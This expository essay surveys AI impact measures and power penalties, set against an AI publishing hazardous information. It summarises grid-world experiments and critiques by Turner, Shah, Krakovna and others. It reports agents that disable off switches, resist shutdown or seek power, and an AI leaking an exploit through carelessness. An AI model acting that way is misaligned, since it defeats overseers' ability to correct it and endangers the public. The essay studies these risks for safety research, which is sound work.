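Suppose the AI does nothing for 20 years after its act and can then complete each test goal immediately. The hazardous document again incurs a penalty of 0.076. Suppose there is also an eleventh test goal, which depends on an industry that would develop only if the AI published a harmless article about a cheaper battery. This goal is worth 1 if the AI publishes the article and 0 if it stays silent. For the article, PENALTY is 1 and SCALE is 9.02, so it incurs a penalty of 0.111, more than the hazardous document.

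If publishing either text would add 1 to the AI's score, the AI publishes neither when λ is above 13.2. Between 9.0 and 13.2, it publishes only the hazardous document, and below 9.0 it publishes both. No value of λ makes it publish only the article.

A penalty on losses alone would distinguish the article from the hazardous document. The article removes no options, so its penalty is zero, while the relative reachability penalty for the hazardous document is still close to 0.07. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* argues more generally that penalising all change hinders desirable change more than penalising losses does. The drawback is that the AI behaves worse around its off switch, which is why Turner and colleagues also counted gains. For hazardous information, a losses-only penalty with a long rollout is probably the best of these measures, provided the designers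 protect the off switch in some other way.

Even this version has the weakness of any penalty that an AI computes from its own position. If misuse ruined one of the AI's ten goals instead of five, the penalty would fall to 0.014 even if the same number of people died. Some proposals therefore measure people's options instead of the AI's.

### Experiments with vases, boxes and off switches

The published experiments test whether an agent avoids damaging things around it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* trained simple learning agents on small grids for 10,000 episodes each. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. It cannot restore the starting position exactly on either route, so the older penalty based on a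 single state gave it no reason to take the longer one. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, the agent with that penalty scored 0, while agents with relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

Another grid contained an off switch. With an inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all change left it alone. This supports Turner and colleagues' reason for penalising gains.

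Turner and colleagues used five grids with 30 randomly chosen test goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. With rollouts, attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Without them it failed the off-switch test, for the reason given above. Relative reachability, in the losses-only form with an inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. As few as five random test goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, which supports Turner and colleagues' claim that designers don't need to list harms in advance.

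Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward on similar grids and on versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes. An ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. An exact version of the future-task reward eliminated side effects in the two-box puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that approximated the reward could handle both, with averages of 0.53 side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle.

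In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a larger test using SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measures how much those patterns differ from how they would have been without the agent. Attainable utility preservation used a single test goal here, the output of a neural network that compressed each view of the game into one number. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning method without a penalty.

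| SafeLife task | Side effects, relative to the agent without a penalty | Reward, relative to the agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

Turner and colleagues were surprised that one test goal was enough and that four or eight did not work better. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so the damage can be detected with nearly any test goal. That may well be true when all of an agent's goals depend on the grid around it. But a random test goal would reveal the harm from releasing hazardous information only if misuse damaged most of what the AI could do.

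None of these environments contains another agent that acts on information it has received. In one of the grids in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a person eats a dish of sushi if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The people in Turner and colleagues' grids pace back and forth or stand in the path of a pallet, and the SafeLife tasks have devices that create new cells at random. The 2020 SafeLife paper says that its method neither assumes nor models another agent, and it warns that an agent's more distant effects may not show up in the values of its test goals. *SafeLife 1.0* had already listed play with several agents as future work. The results are good evidence that these penalties can stop an agent from wrecking its immediate surroundings, but the experiments do not test harm that results from a reader's decision to act on information.

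*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same form of penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, and tests whether the penalty restrains a deliberately misaligned coding agent and reduces ethical violations in a set of games. Such a penalty would discourage an agent from releasing a dangerous document if the overseers recognised the danger, regardless of which of its own options the agent stood to lose.

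## Penalising the AI's gain in power

For AI systems more capable than people, Turner came to favour penalising only the AI's gain in power, by which he means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The designer no longer has to choose variables or test goals, but the penalty depends on a claim about why an AI would cause a catastrophe. The release of hazardous information is a hard case for that claim.

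### From catastrophe to power

Turner begins with a dispute over land in which one person builds a settlement and another seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The newcomer can now farm and trade there, and the builder can't. The newcomer could still give the builder what the builder wants, but doesn't need to. Acts like this change what people can do and who can do it.

Turner defines an objective catastrophe as an event that "destroys a lot of agents' abilities to get what they want", like the meteor in his account of objective impact. The agents don't have to be there when it happens. For example, smashing an empty fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live in it.

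Almost any event is a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. Tying a shoe, for example, is a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied one. Turner thinks human goals are harder to ruin, because people who still have energy, resources, time and skill can usually build something good after a loss. He therefore concludes that most human catastrophes are objective. He tests this on an event that traumatises humans but does not affect trout or AIs. The victims would be worse even at surviving or building red cubes, so they have lost power in general, although the harm looks specific to human values.

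Control over the future helps with nearly any goal, and two agents with different goals cannot both have all of it, so an AI with the wrong goal would push people aside because they were in its way. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that the optimal policy for an unaligned goal tends to cause a catastrophe because of the incentive to seek power. An optimal policy is the plan that achieves a goal best, and a goal is unaligned if that plan is not what people want. The conjecture rests on the claims that people who keep control over the future also keep reasonably good long-term prospects, and that an AI would realistically take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. Turner sets aside "evil" goals, which value harm for its own sake.

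If the conjecture is right, an AI that loses enough reward whenever it gains power has no reason to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value. If asked to make paperclips, it would not build many factories or copy itself, but it might make existing production slightly more efficient.

The AI would not have to trace its effects through the world either. Turner imagines an agent whose step north somehow causes a tornado in the east and whose step south causes a volcanic eruption in the west. With an impact measure based on the state of the world, we have to decide which of these effects the agent is responsible for. Turner advises ignoring that question. This simplifies cases like the tornado, but nearly all the harm from releasing hazardous information lies in distant effects of this kind.

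### Measuring power by the AI's own goal

An AI could get around a penalty based on test goals. If the only test goal is survival, for example, the AI could build a machine that watches its behaviour and reduces its abilities whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. Its measured ability to survive would stay the same while its power to pursue its real goal grew. Turner proposes using the AI's real goal as the test goal, so that the penalty rises when the AI becomes better able to achieve it.

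One commenter did not understand what this meant, since working towards a goal over time largely means becoming better able to reach it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will lose his job if he expands capacity or upgrades the machines. The commenter asked whether the manager would be allowed to repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or spread propaganda that leads other people to hand over their paperclips. Turner called these good questions but put off answering them. The propaganda case is the most similar to releasing hazardous information, because both work through information and other people's choices.

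Another commenter objected that this version could not avoid side effects even in principle. As far as she could tell, it had been tested only on the off-switch grid. Turner accepted that nobody had validated it thoroughly.

At the end of the essays that set out the argument, he listed his confidence in its parts:

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |
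| For superhuman AI, penalising gains in the AI's ability to achieve its own goal works better than using other goals | 65% |
| Some version of attainable utility preservation solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for AI below human level | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Agents that powerful reinforcement learning trains on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
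| The power penalty as a concept prevents catastrophe, assuming the conjecture | 85% |
| Changes in attainable utility describe how people feel impact | 95% |

Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the penalty works as intended. Turner was much less confident that a simple formula would work.

### A catastrophe that gives the AI nothing

Suppose a stranger follows the AI's published method and starts a pandemic that ends civilisation. This is an objective catastrophe by Turner's definition, because many agents lose their abilities. The definition does not require non-human agents, such as animals or machines, to be among them, and it does not specify who must cause the event.

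Smaller harms may fall outside the definition. When a commenter described an AI that kills its user, Turner replied that this would be bad but not a catastrophe in his sense, which he compared to Toby Ord's account of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*. On that stricter reading, neither an attack on a hospital network nor a pandemic that kills millions would count as a catastrophe if humanity recovered.

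Even for the worst pandemic, whether the harm is an objective impact is one question, and whether the penalty responds to it is another.

| Event | Objective catastrophe? | Does the AI gain power? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over the world to make paperclips | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger uses an AI's document to start a pandemic that ends civilisation | Yes | No |
| A stranger uses an AI's exploit against one hospital network | No | No |
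| An AI copies itself onto spare servers and leaves the copies idle | No | Yes |

The penalty depends only on the last column. When a commenter asked about an AI that pursued its goal while avoiding objective catastrophes, Turner replied that he was not proposing to optimise for that directly, and that objective catastrophe was "just a useful concept". The concept explains why people should fear the pandemic, but the penalty has no term for it.

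The people who gain power from a release are its readers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Free information can only widen that range, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. So the AI may gain power when it works out a hazardous method, and readers may gain power when they learn it, without the AI losing any. Tarsney points out that agents don't always take this kind of power from one another. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each will defer to whatever anyone else suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings.

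A penalty on the AI's own gain in power therefore applies, if at all, when the AI discovers the method, and hardly applies when it tells everyone else. A commenter raised the issue of discovery with Turner, asking whether an AI that has to invent a better solar cell may read a materials science textbook, given that knowledge is power. Turner said it would depend on how much power the AI gained by reading it compared with other plans.

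He also confirmed that the idealised penalty does not directly penalise a gain in power for the AI's user. The commenter in that exchange had worried that a new solar cell would enrich its owner at other people's expense, and added that AIs of this kind might be quite good at making open-source things. Giving everyone the design of a solar cell is a generous way to avoid concentrating power, but doing the same with a pathogen may be the worst thing the AI could do.

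### Would the AI have a reason to publish?

Turner would argue that the AI has no motive. In reply to a worry about AIs that learn to persuade people, he asked why an agent would get someone else to do something catastrophic if it was not trying to become better able to achieve its own goal.

Penalising the AI's gain in power works when the AI would release information as a means to power. Suppose misuse would remove the people who restrain the AI and double the value of what it can achieve. In the publication example, publishing raises the chance of misuse by 13.7 percentage points, so the AI's expected gain is 0.137 times the value of what it can achieve now. Before any scaling, the penalty is this gain multiplied by a weight λ, so a λ above 1 makes the penalty larger than the gain and removes the motive to publish. The penalty tracks the harm in this case because the AI gains power from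 it.

Often, though, the motive would come from a user. Suppose an AI earns reward for answering questions well, and somebody asks it for the method. Answering scores 1 and leaves the AI no more powerful than before. Turner suggested that AIs with this penalty could "perhaps" still compete at answering questions, so a designer might well use one for that. If the AI refuses, the cause must be something other than the power penalty. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, but a refusal of that sort depends on what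 the model has learned about right and wrong, not on how much power the AI would gain.

Publishing may also be the AI's task. Suppose an AI earns reward for publishing findings and has one left, worth 1. With the discount factor of 0.996 from Turner and colleagues' experiments, publishing now is worth 1, and waiting one step before publishing is worth 0.996. Publishing now therefore raises the AI's ability to achieve its goal by about 0.4%, and λ would have to exceed 249 to prevent it. The threshold would be the same if the finding were a cake recipe, or if the yearly chance of misuse rose from 2% to 50%. A power penalty could discourage this AI from acquiring a second laboratory, but would do almost nothing to discourage it from publishing a finding it already holds. Turner notes in passing that a goal may reward a catastrophe directly, as well as indirectly through power-seeking. An AI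 rewarded for publishing is close to the direct case, because its goal rewards the act that causes the harm.

An AI can also release hazardous information through carelessness, without any motive to do so. An AI that repairs software might leave a working exploit in a public log because checking the log takes time. Suppose checking reduces the AI's reward by 0.01, and skipping the check has the same effect as publishing in the publication example. The power penalty is the same whatever the log contains, so the AI skips the check. A penalty on the difference between whole futures would be 0.137μ, so the AI would check the log for any μ above about 0.073. One reviewer of Turner's argument liked the conjecture partly because he thought researchers should concentrate on AIs that cause catastrophe intentionally, rather than try to guarantee that accidents never happen. That is a reasonable way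 to divide the work, but careless releases then need some other safeguard.

### Limits of the argument

Turner acknowledges several limits to his argument. It considers a single capable AI acting on the world and leaves out structural risk, by which he means the wider consequences of other people deploying similar agents. It also leaves out people who might misuse information the AI releases, though they are a different kind of actor. Turner also accepts that some catastrophes have nothing to do with power-seeking. For instance, an AI that mismanaged a power grid could trigger a nuclear war. An AI that carelessly released hazardous information could likewise cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

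The penalty also restricts well-meaning AIs. Turner says it probably rules out an AI that secures the future single-handedly, because such an AI would need the power to stop others. After a release, people might want an AI to build up vaccine production or search for anyone trying the method, and a strict penalty would penalise the AI for gaining the capacity to do that work.

Some commenters objected to the wording of the conjecture. One compared it to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but even with oxygen they would still die of other causes. Similarly, unaligned goals might tend to cause catastrophe through power-seeking, and still cause it by another route if the penalty prevented power-seeking. The commenter suggested a stronger wording, which Turner had used in explanations elsewhere, that if the optimal policy for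 a goal that is not evil is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. The case for the penalty needs this stronger version. An AI whose task is to publish findings looks like a counterexample to it, at least if one of the findings is dangerous enough.

By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about using impact measures to control very capable AI. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he imagined a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Competition would push firms to turn it up a little further, and since each firm would decide for itself, the least cautious would determine the risk. If ten firms each had a 5% chance of turning it too far, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. One firm is enough for a release of hazardous information, because copies of the information spread. Turner was also concerned that impact measures do not address inner alignment,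 the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers used in training.

The host, Daniel Filan, asked why the measure is based on the robot's abilities when a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer display it. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify, and that if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing, there is some limit to how much worse their prospects can get. That reasoning fits a robot in a house better than an AI that releases hazardous information, because correcting the AI afterwards does not delete the document from anyone else's computer, and an AI that could still do the right thing might have no way to stop the reader.

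Turner later added a warning to the essays, which treat a reward function as a statement of the AI's goal. He now regards this as a serious misconception and thinks a reward works more like a setting for how strongly each training experience changes the system. Subtracting a penalty during training may therefore make some behaviour less common without producing an AI that wants to avoid power. This weakens the defence from motive, because nobody can infer the trained system's motives from the formula.

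### Whether to expect power-seeking

The case for the penalty also assumes that capable AIs would seek dangerous amounts of power if nothing stopped them. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not establish the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

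Thorstad then examines a theorem that Turner published with four co-authors in 2021. Roughly, it shows that keeping options open is the better choice under most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world. Shutdown leaves only one option, so the agent would avoid it under most of these reassignments. Thorstad replies that resistance to shutdown matters mainly once an AI already has dangerous aims, and that the theorem does not show that an AI will have such aims.

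Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. Either Dreamland gives designers an easy fix, or sophisticated agents would see that its states are all much alike, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do. His third objection is that training does not assign values at random. A person who helps an old lady across the street could not easily have had the opposite values, even though swapping two numbers in a table would produce them.

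These objections seem strongest against the idea that an AI would seize control regardless of how it was trained. If they succeed, the danger that the power penalty guards against is less likely than Turner supposed. They are no reason to worry less about an AI answering the wrong question, publishing a dangerous finding or leaving an exploit in a log, since an AI can do all of these without wanting power.

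Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of power-seeking. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown and shows that, if one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which lets it avoid that outcome with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Without knowing more about an agent's goals, nobody can rank these two options by power in a way that predicts which one the agent will choose.

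Turner's version avoids this difficulty by measuring power against the AI's own goal, but that leaves out what readers could do with a document. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be easiest to predict in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much harder to predict in a world with many competing actors, where no agent can hope for that much. An AI in such a world could still release hazardous information, which may fit in a file of a few kilobytes.

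## Judging harm by human values

Suppose an AI is ready to post two documents of equal length that would reach the same number of readers. One contains a design for a vaccine and the other a design for a biological weapon. Nearly anyone who understood them would publish the vaccine design and withhold the weapon design. Several researchers doubt that an impact measure could lead the AI to do the same without information about human values.

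### A vaccine and a weapon

With the numbers from the publication example, posting the weapon design raises the chance of a deadly outbreak within 20 years from 19.6% to 33.2%. Posting the vaccine design, which protects against a natural disease, lowers that chance from 33.2% to 19.6%. Posting either document adds 1 to the AI's score. As before, the AI has ten test goals, and an outbreak would ruin five of them.

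| Measure | Weapon design | Vaccine design |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | One file | One file |
| Difference between whole futures (total variation distance) | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Attainable utility preservation, 20-year rollout | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Relative reachability, 20-year rollout | 0.068 | 0 |

Comparing whole futures gives both documents the same penalty because the distance ignores the direction of the change. Attainable utility preservation gives the vaccine a slightly larger penalty than the weapon because it divides the change by what the AI could achieve if it did nothing, which is less in a world without the vaccine. With λ between 12.2 and 13.2, the AI would publish only the weapon design.

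Relative reachability counts only losses and does separate the documents. This apparent counterexample to the doubters depends on the list of goals, since an outbreak sets back five of them and helps none. Suppose the list instead contains a goal worth 1 if no outbreak occurs and an opposite goal worth 1 if one does, and the AI can do nothing about outbreaks itself. The weapon document causes the AI a loss of 0.137 on one goal and the vaccine document causes the same loss on the other, so the average loss is 0.068 for both.

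Turner could reply that such a list is artificial, because a catastrophe makes almost any goal harder to achieve. That is plausible for a pandemic that ruins a society, but less so for an exploit that lets one group rob another, because the thieves gain roughly what the victims lose.

To illustrate the problem, Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward rises with production, but it receives a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some reactions give off harmless waste such as oxygen, while others give off poison. The AI has a reason to choose whichever reaction makes the most product with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. If the penalty has a large weight, the AI shuts the plant down, and if the weight is smaller, the risk of poisoning remains. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing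 carbon dioxide, even if it discovered a free way to do so.

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed comparing whole futures, made a similar argument with a bucket of water beside a swimming pool. A robot can kick the bucket into the pool or walk around it. If the bucket holds ordinary water, nobody minds. If the water has sentimental value for someone, kicking it into the pool destroys something nobody can recover. The two cases are physically the same, so only human preferences distinguish them.

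Turner answered that his agent would walk around the bucket, and that little would be lost if it did. In his view, an impact measure only has to stop the AI from taking people's power. Armstrong replied that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or do something equivalent. An AI that avoids every act that some conceivable goal would count as irreparable harm cannot act at all. Withholding both documents is like walking around the bucket. Withholding the weapon does no harm, but if the AI never publishes the vaccine, people die of a disease that it could have prevented.

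### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks an impact measure will struggle to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure does not depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI do valuable work. Two of these are easy to achieve together. If an AI can score at most 1 on its task, a fixed penalty of 1.01 for doing anything is objective and safe, but not useful, because the AI never acts.

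With the two documents, the conflict appears when the designer sets the penalty's weight, μ. If the penalty is the total variation distance, any μ above about 7.3 blocks both documents, which is safe but useless to people who need the vaccine. Any smaller μ lets both through. To publish only the vaccine, the designer has to add the information that outbreaks are bad, which means the measure is no longer objective.

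Shah presents the conflict between the three properties as a challenge that anyone proposing a measure should be able to answer, but he does not claim to have proved that they conflict. One of his examples involves the release of information. He doubted that attainable utility preservation would let an AI design a robot to care for elderly people, and suggested that if it did, people might learn enough from the design to build a dangerous AI.

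Turner urged caution about impossibility claims because researchers had believed such claims about impact measures before, and it is hard to tell a real impossibility from a solution that nobody has found yet. He also argued that his measure picks up some human values indirectly. If an AI upsets people, they are more likely to switch it off, which affects its ability to achieve its test goals. Shah liked this idea but pointed out that the strength of this effect depends on the environment, and that the more a measure relies on it, the less objective the measure is. For hazardous information, people's disapproval helps only if they understand the danger before the AI publishes, and the person who asked for the document may approve of it.

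Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, suspects that harmful side effects in the real world are too complicated to capture in a formula. He notes that Turner has the easier goal of preventing catastrophes. But an AI that only avoids catastrophes could still do a lot of lesser harm while inventing a better widget or advancing somebody's career. People would have to reserve it for work such as reducing existential risk, where some lesser harm might be worth accepting.

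Daniel Filan argues that running any important program has countless knock-on effects, and that an impact measure must pick out the ones that matter to people. He expects that teaching it to do this would take about as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly. If so, designers could teach the AI those values and drop the impact measure. He calls this an impression rather than a settled belief.

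Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has a similar worry about randomly chosen test goals, because most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules, which nobody cares about. Limiting the AI to what humans can perceive would remove many such details, but people fail to notice some things that matter to them, such as a poisonous gas. She therefore suspects that no measure can be both useful and entirely neutral.

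She does not think neutrality matters much in itself, though, as long as a measure is easier to design than a full account of human values. She gives the example of a method that infers what people care about from the state of the world when the AI arrives. As Lindner and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An AI using it might learn something about hazardous information from the locks on laboratory freezers, or from software companies that keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but there would be no such evidence about a completely new kind of hazard.

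Krakovna's test seems fairer than strict neutrality. A designer can tell the vaccine from the weapon by specifying only that outbreaks are bad, which is a very small part of human values. Other cases require specifying more of those values. An exploit might help the police read a kidnapper's messages and a dictatorship read a journalist's, and a designer would have to weigh one use against the other.

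Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questions whether low impact is the right aim. He wants AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and keep up with a world that other AI systems are changing quickly. That work is meant to have large effects, and he asks in what sense a terrible outcome would have a larger objective impact than the intended one. He thinks low impact makes sense if humanity could transform the world quickly, has decided not to, and mainly fears doing so by accident, but he considers this situation unlikely. Publishing the vaccine during an epidemic is also meant to have a large effect, which is why the designers would want the AI to do it.

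### Counting effects on other people

One remedy is to measure what happens to people instead of what happens to the world or to the AI. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to the agency of others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build other people's prospects into the AI's reward. In their basic setting, the AI completes its task and stops, and then other people or machines act in the world it has left behind. The AI's reward for its last step is

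α₁ r + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

Here r is the AI's ordinary reward and s′ is the state of the world when it stops. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from that state onwards. P(V) is the probability of that value function, and γ is the discount factor. Different Vs can stand for different people, or for different goals that one person may have. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The AI cares only about its own task if α₂ is zero, and only about others if α₁ is zero.

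They also propose two variations. In one, the lowest V replaces the average, so the AI tries to improve the worst case. In the other, min(V(s′), V(s₀)) replaces V(s′), where s₀ is the starting state. The AI then loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world in which agents need wood, a hammer and a key to make a box in a factory. There is only one key, and a selfish agent keeps it, so the next agent can never finish. When two agents worked at the same time, the selfish agent scored −24 and the other −123. When α₂ exceeded about 0.011, the first agent returned the key. This lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, which explains the threshold of 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, which lowered its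 own score by eight more points and raised the other agent's by eight.

A large caring coefficient can also lead to harm. In another grid, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 points if anybody walks through it. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the AI takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

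An example with 100 people, whose value functions are equally likely, shows how these rewards apply to hazardous information. One person wants to misuse the AI's document, which would make each of the other 99 worse off by 1 point. As in the publication example, publishing raises the probability of misuse from 19.6% to 33.2%. The table shows how publishing changes the AI's reward, excluding its task reward, when α₂ and γ both equal 1.

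| How the reward counts people | Misuser gains 10 from the document | Misuser gains 20 from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | −0.035 | +0.065 |
| Worst-off person only | −0.137 | −0.137 |
| Losses since the start only | −0.135 | −0.135 |

The average includes the danger to the other 99, but one reader who wants the document badly enough can outweigh them all. This can happen because different agents may measure their rewards on very different scales, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. The worst-case rule avoids this problem in the table, but it can also favor publishing. If the misuser would be at −5 without the document, the misuser is the worst-off person, and the AI gains 4.67 by publishing.

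Counting only losses gives the most sensible result here, because the misuser's gain then cannot offset anyone's loss. Alamdari and colleagues also allow a separate caring coefficient for each agent, so a designer could set the misuser's to zero. But the designer would need to know who the misuser is, and nobody knows that when the AI posts a document publicly.

All of these figures assume that the value functions of the 99 already include the risk from a stranger who has read the document. If an AI's model of other people leaves out that stranger, publishing does not change their estimated values and the AI's reward does not fall. Alamdari and colleagues do not try to explain how an AI would obtain realistic value functions. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an earlier paper, offers a simple substitute, in which the AI estimates the reward it would receive in another agent's place,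 and suggests that such methods could complement impact measures. But an AI that cannot fall ill might estimate that it would lose very little in the place of a pandemic's victims.

The AI's reward also includes these effects on others only when it stops, so it may have a reason never to stop. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best plan always ends if γ is 1, every step gives the AI a negative reward and the AI can always finish. An AI that earns a positive reward for each publication doesn't meet these conditions. It might keep publishing hazardous documents and put off the penalty for all of them.

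### Side effects on what people know

The grid worlds in *Be Considerate* contain physical objects such as keys and hammers, whereas releasing hazardous information mainly changes what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to knowledge and belief. An epistemic side effect is a change in what some agent knows or believes that the AI's objective did not explicitly specify. For example, a robot that rearranges a kitchen may leave its owner with false beliefs about where the plates are, or with no idea at all.

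True beliefs can also do harm. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease. Klassen and colleagues cite Bostrom's work on information hazards for many other cases.

A person's behaviour now depends on what that person has seen as well as on the state of the world. Klassen and colleagues therefore replace V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is the history of the person's observations. The AI's final reward becomes

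α₁ r + γ α₂ E[V(h, s′)]

where E is the average over the value functions that the person might have.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in. The human did not watch the robot and cannot see inside closed cupboards. They compared their robot with one that ignores the human and with one that considers the human but assumes the human can see everything. The table shows how many points the human loses because of the robot.

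| Experiment | Robot with the new reward | Robot that ignores the human | Robot that assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Human wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B. Human wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C. Human wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
| D. Floor is wet and a sign warns of it | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E. A cupboard contains expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

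In the first three experiments, the robot with the new reward loses four extra points by putting everything back where the human expects to find it. In experiment D, the other two robots walk over the warning sign and knock it down, so the human slips.

Experiment E is the closest to a release of hazardous information. The other robots leave the cupboard open, and the human sees the food but not that it has expired. The human correctly believes there is food in the cupboard, eats it and falls ill. The robot with the new reward takes one extra step to close the door. Here an AI withholds true information because of what a person would do with it, although the researchers wrote the human's possible plans by hand and computed the values from them.

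The person in the kitchen harms only themselves, but the same formula can reward the AI for releasing information that someone uses against others. A reader who wants to make a pathogen is better able to do so after reading the document, so V(h, s′) goes up. The victims haven't read it, so their own histories stay the same, and the danger to them comes from what the reader now knows. A version of the formula for many people would need a value function for each victim that depends on what every potential attacker has learned.

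The definition also leaves a gap when a user asks for the information. If the AI's task is to explain the method to that user, the user's new knowledge is part of the objective rather than a side effect. What anyone else learns by later reading a copy would still count as a side effect.

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests how a robot could estimate the value functions. The robot would draw possible human goals at random, work out how a person with each goal would act, and calculate how well that person would do. To do this, the robot must be able to take the same actions as the human and know what the human can observe. A random draw of possible readers might easily miss the rare person who wants to kill. An AI confined to a server also can't take the same actions as a person in a laboratory.

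### Judging the message itself

A designer can also have a person, a committee or another AI judge each document before the AI publishes it, and base the penalty on that verdict. Companies that run language models already do something similar when they train a model to refuse certain requests or when they filter its answers.

Convergence Analysis suggests a quick procedure for people who work on advanced technology or catastrophic risks. They should first consider how potent a piece of information is, which depends on how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If it is potent, they should consider how many others already have it or will soon find it. Many people know that nuclear weapons are possible, so it makes more sense to control nuclear materials than to hide the idea. A new way to engineer a virus is both potent and rare, so it is worth restricting the information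 itself. The options range from publishing only part of it, or sharing it with a few trusted people, to abandoning the research and checking whether anybody else is pursuing it.

The same procedure works in reverse for beneficial information. A cure for cancer is also potent and rare, and Convergence Analysis suggests developing it and telling more doctors and patients. Potency and rarity are therefore nearly value-neutral, since a vaccine and a weapon can rate equally on both. They help a reviewer decide which documents deserve close attention, but somebody still has to judge whether the effects would be good or bad.

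In biology, even that judgement can be difficult. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that there is no clear line between information that could only do harm and information that is safe to share. Research into how a common drug works might help someone make a pathogen that resists it, while facts about a dangerous pathogen can help people prepare defences. A fixed list of forbidden topics doesn't solve this problem. The US policy they discuss covered only seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and they think hazardous work outside those limits is easy to imagine.

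The danger also depends on who might read the document. A rogue state may be able to use information that is useless to a terrorist without a laboratory. Lewis and colleagues add that a few highly skilled attackers probably already know the easily discovered facts, so publishing those facts helps them little. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even these facts may remove an obstacle that many could not have overcome.

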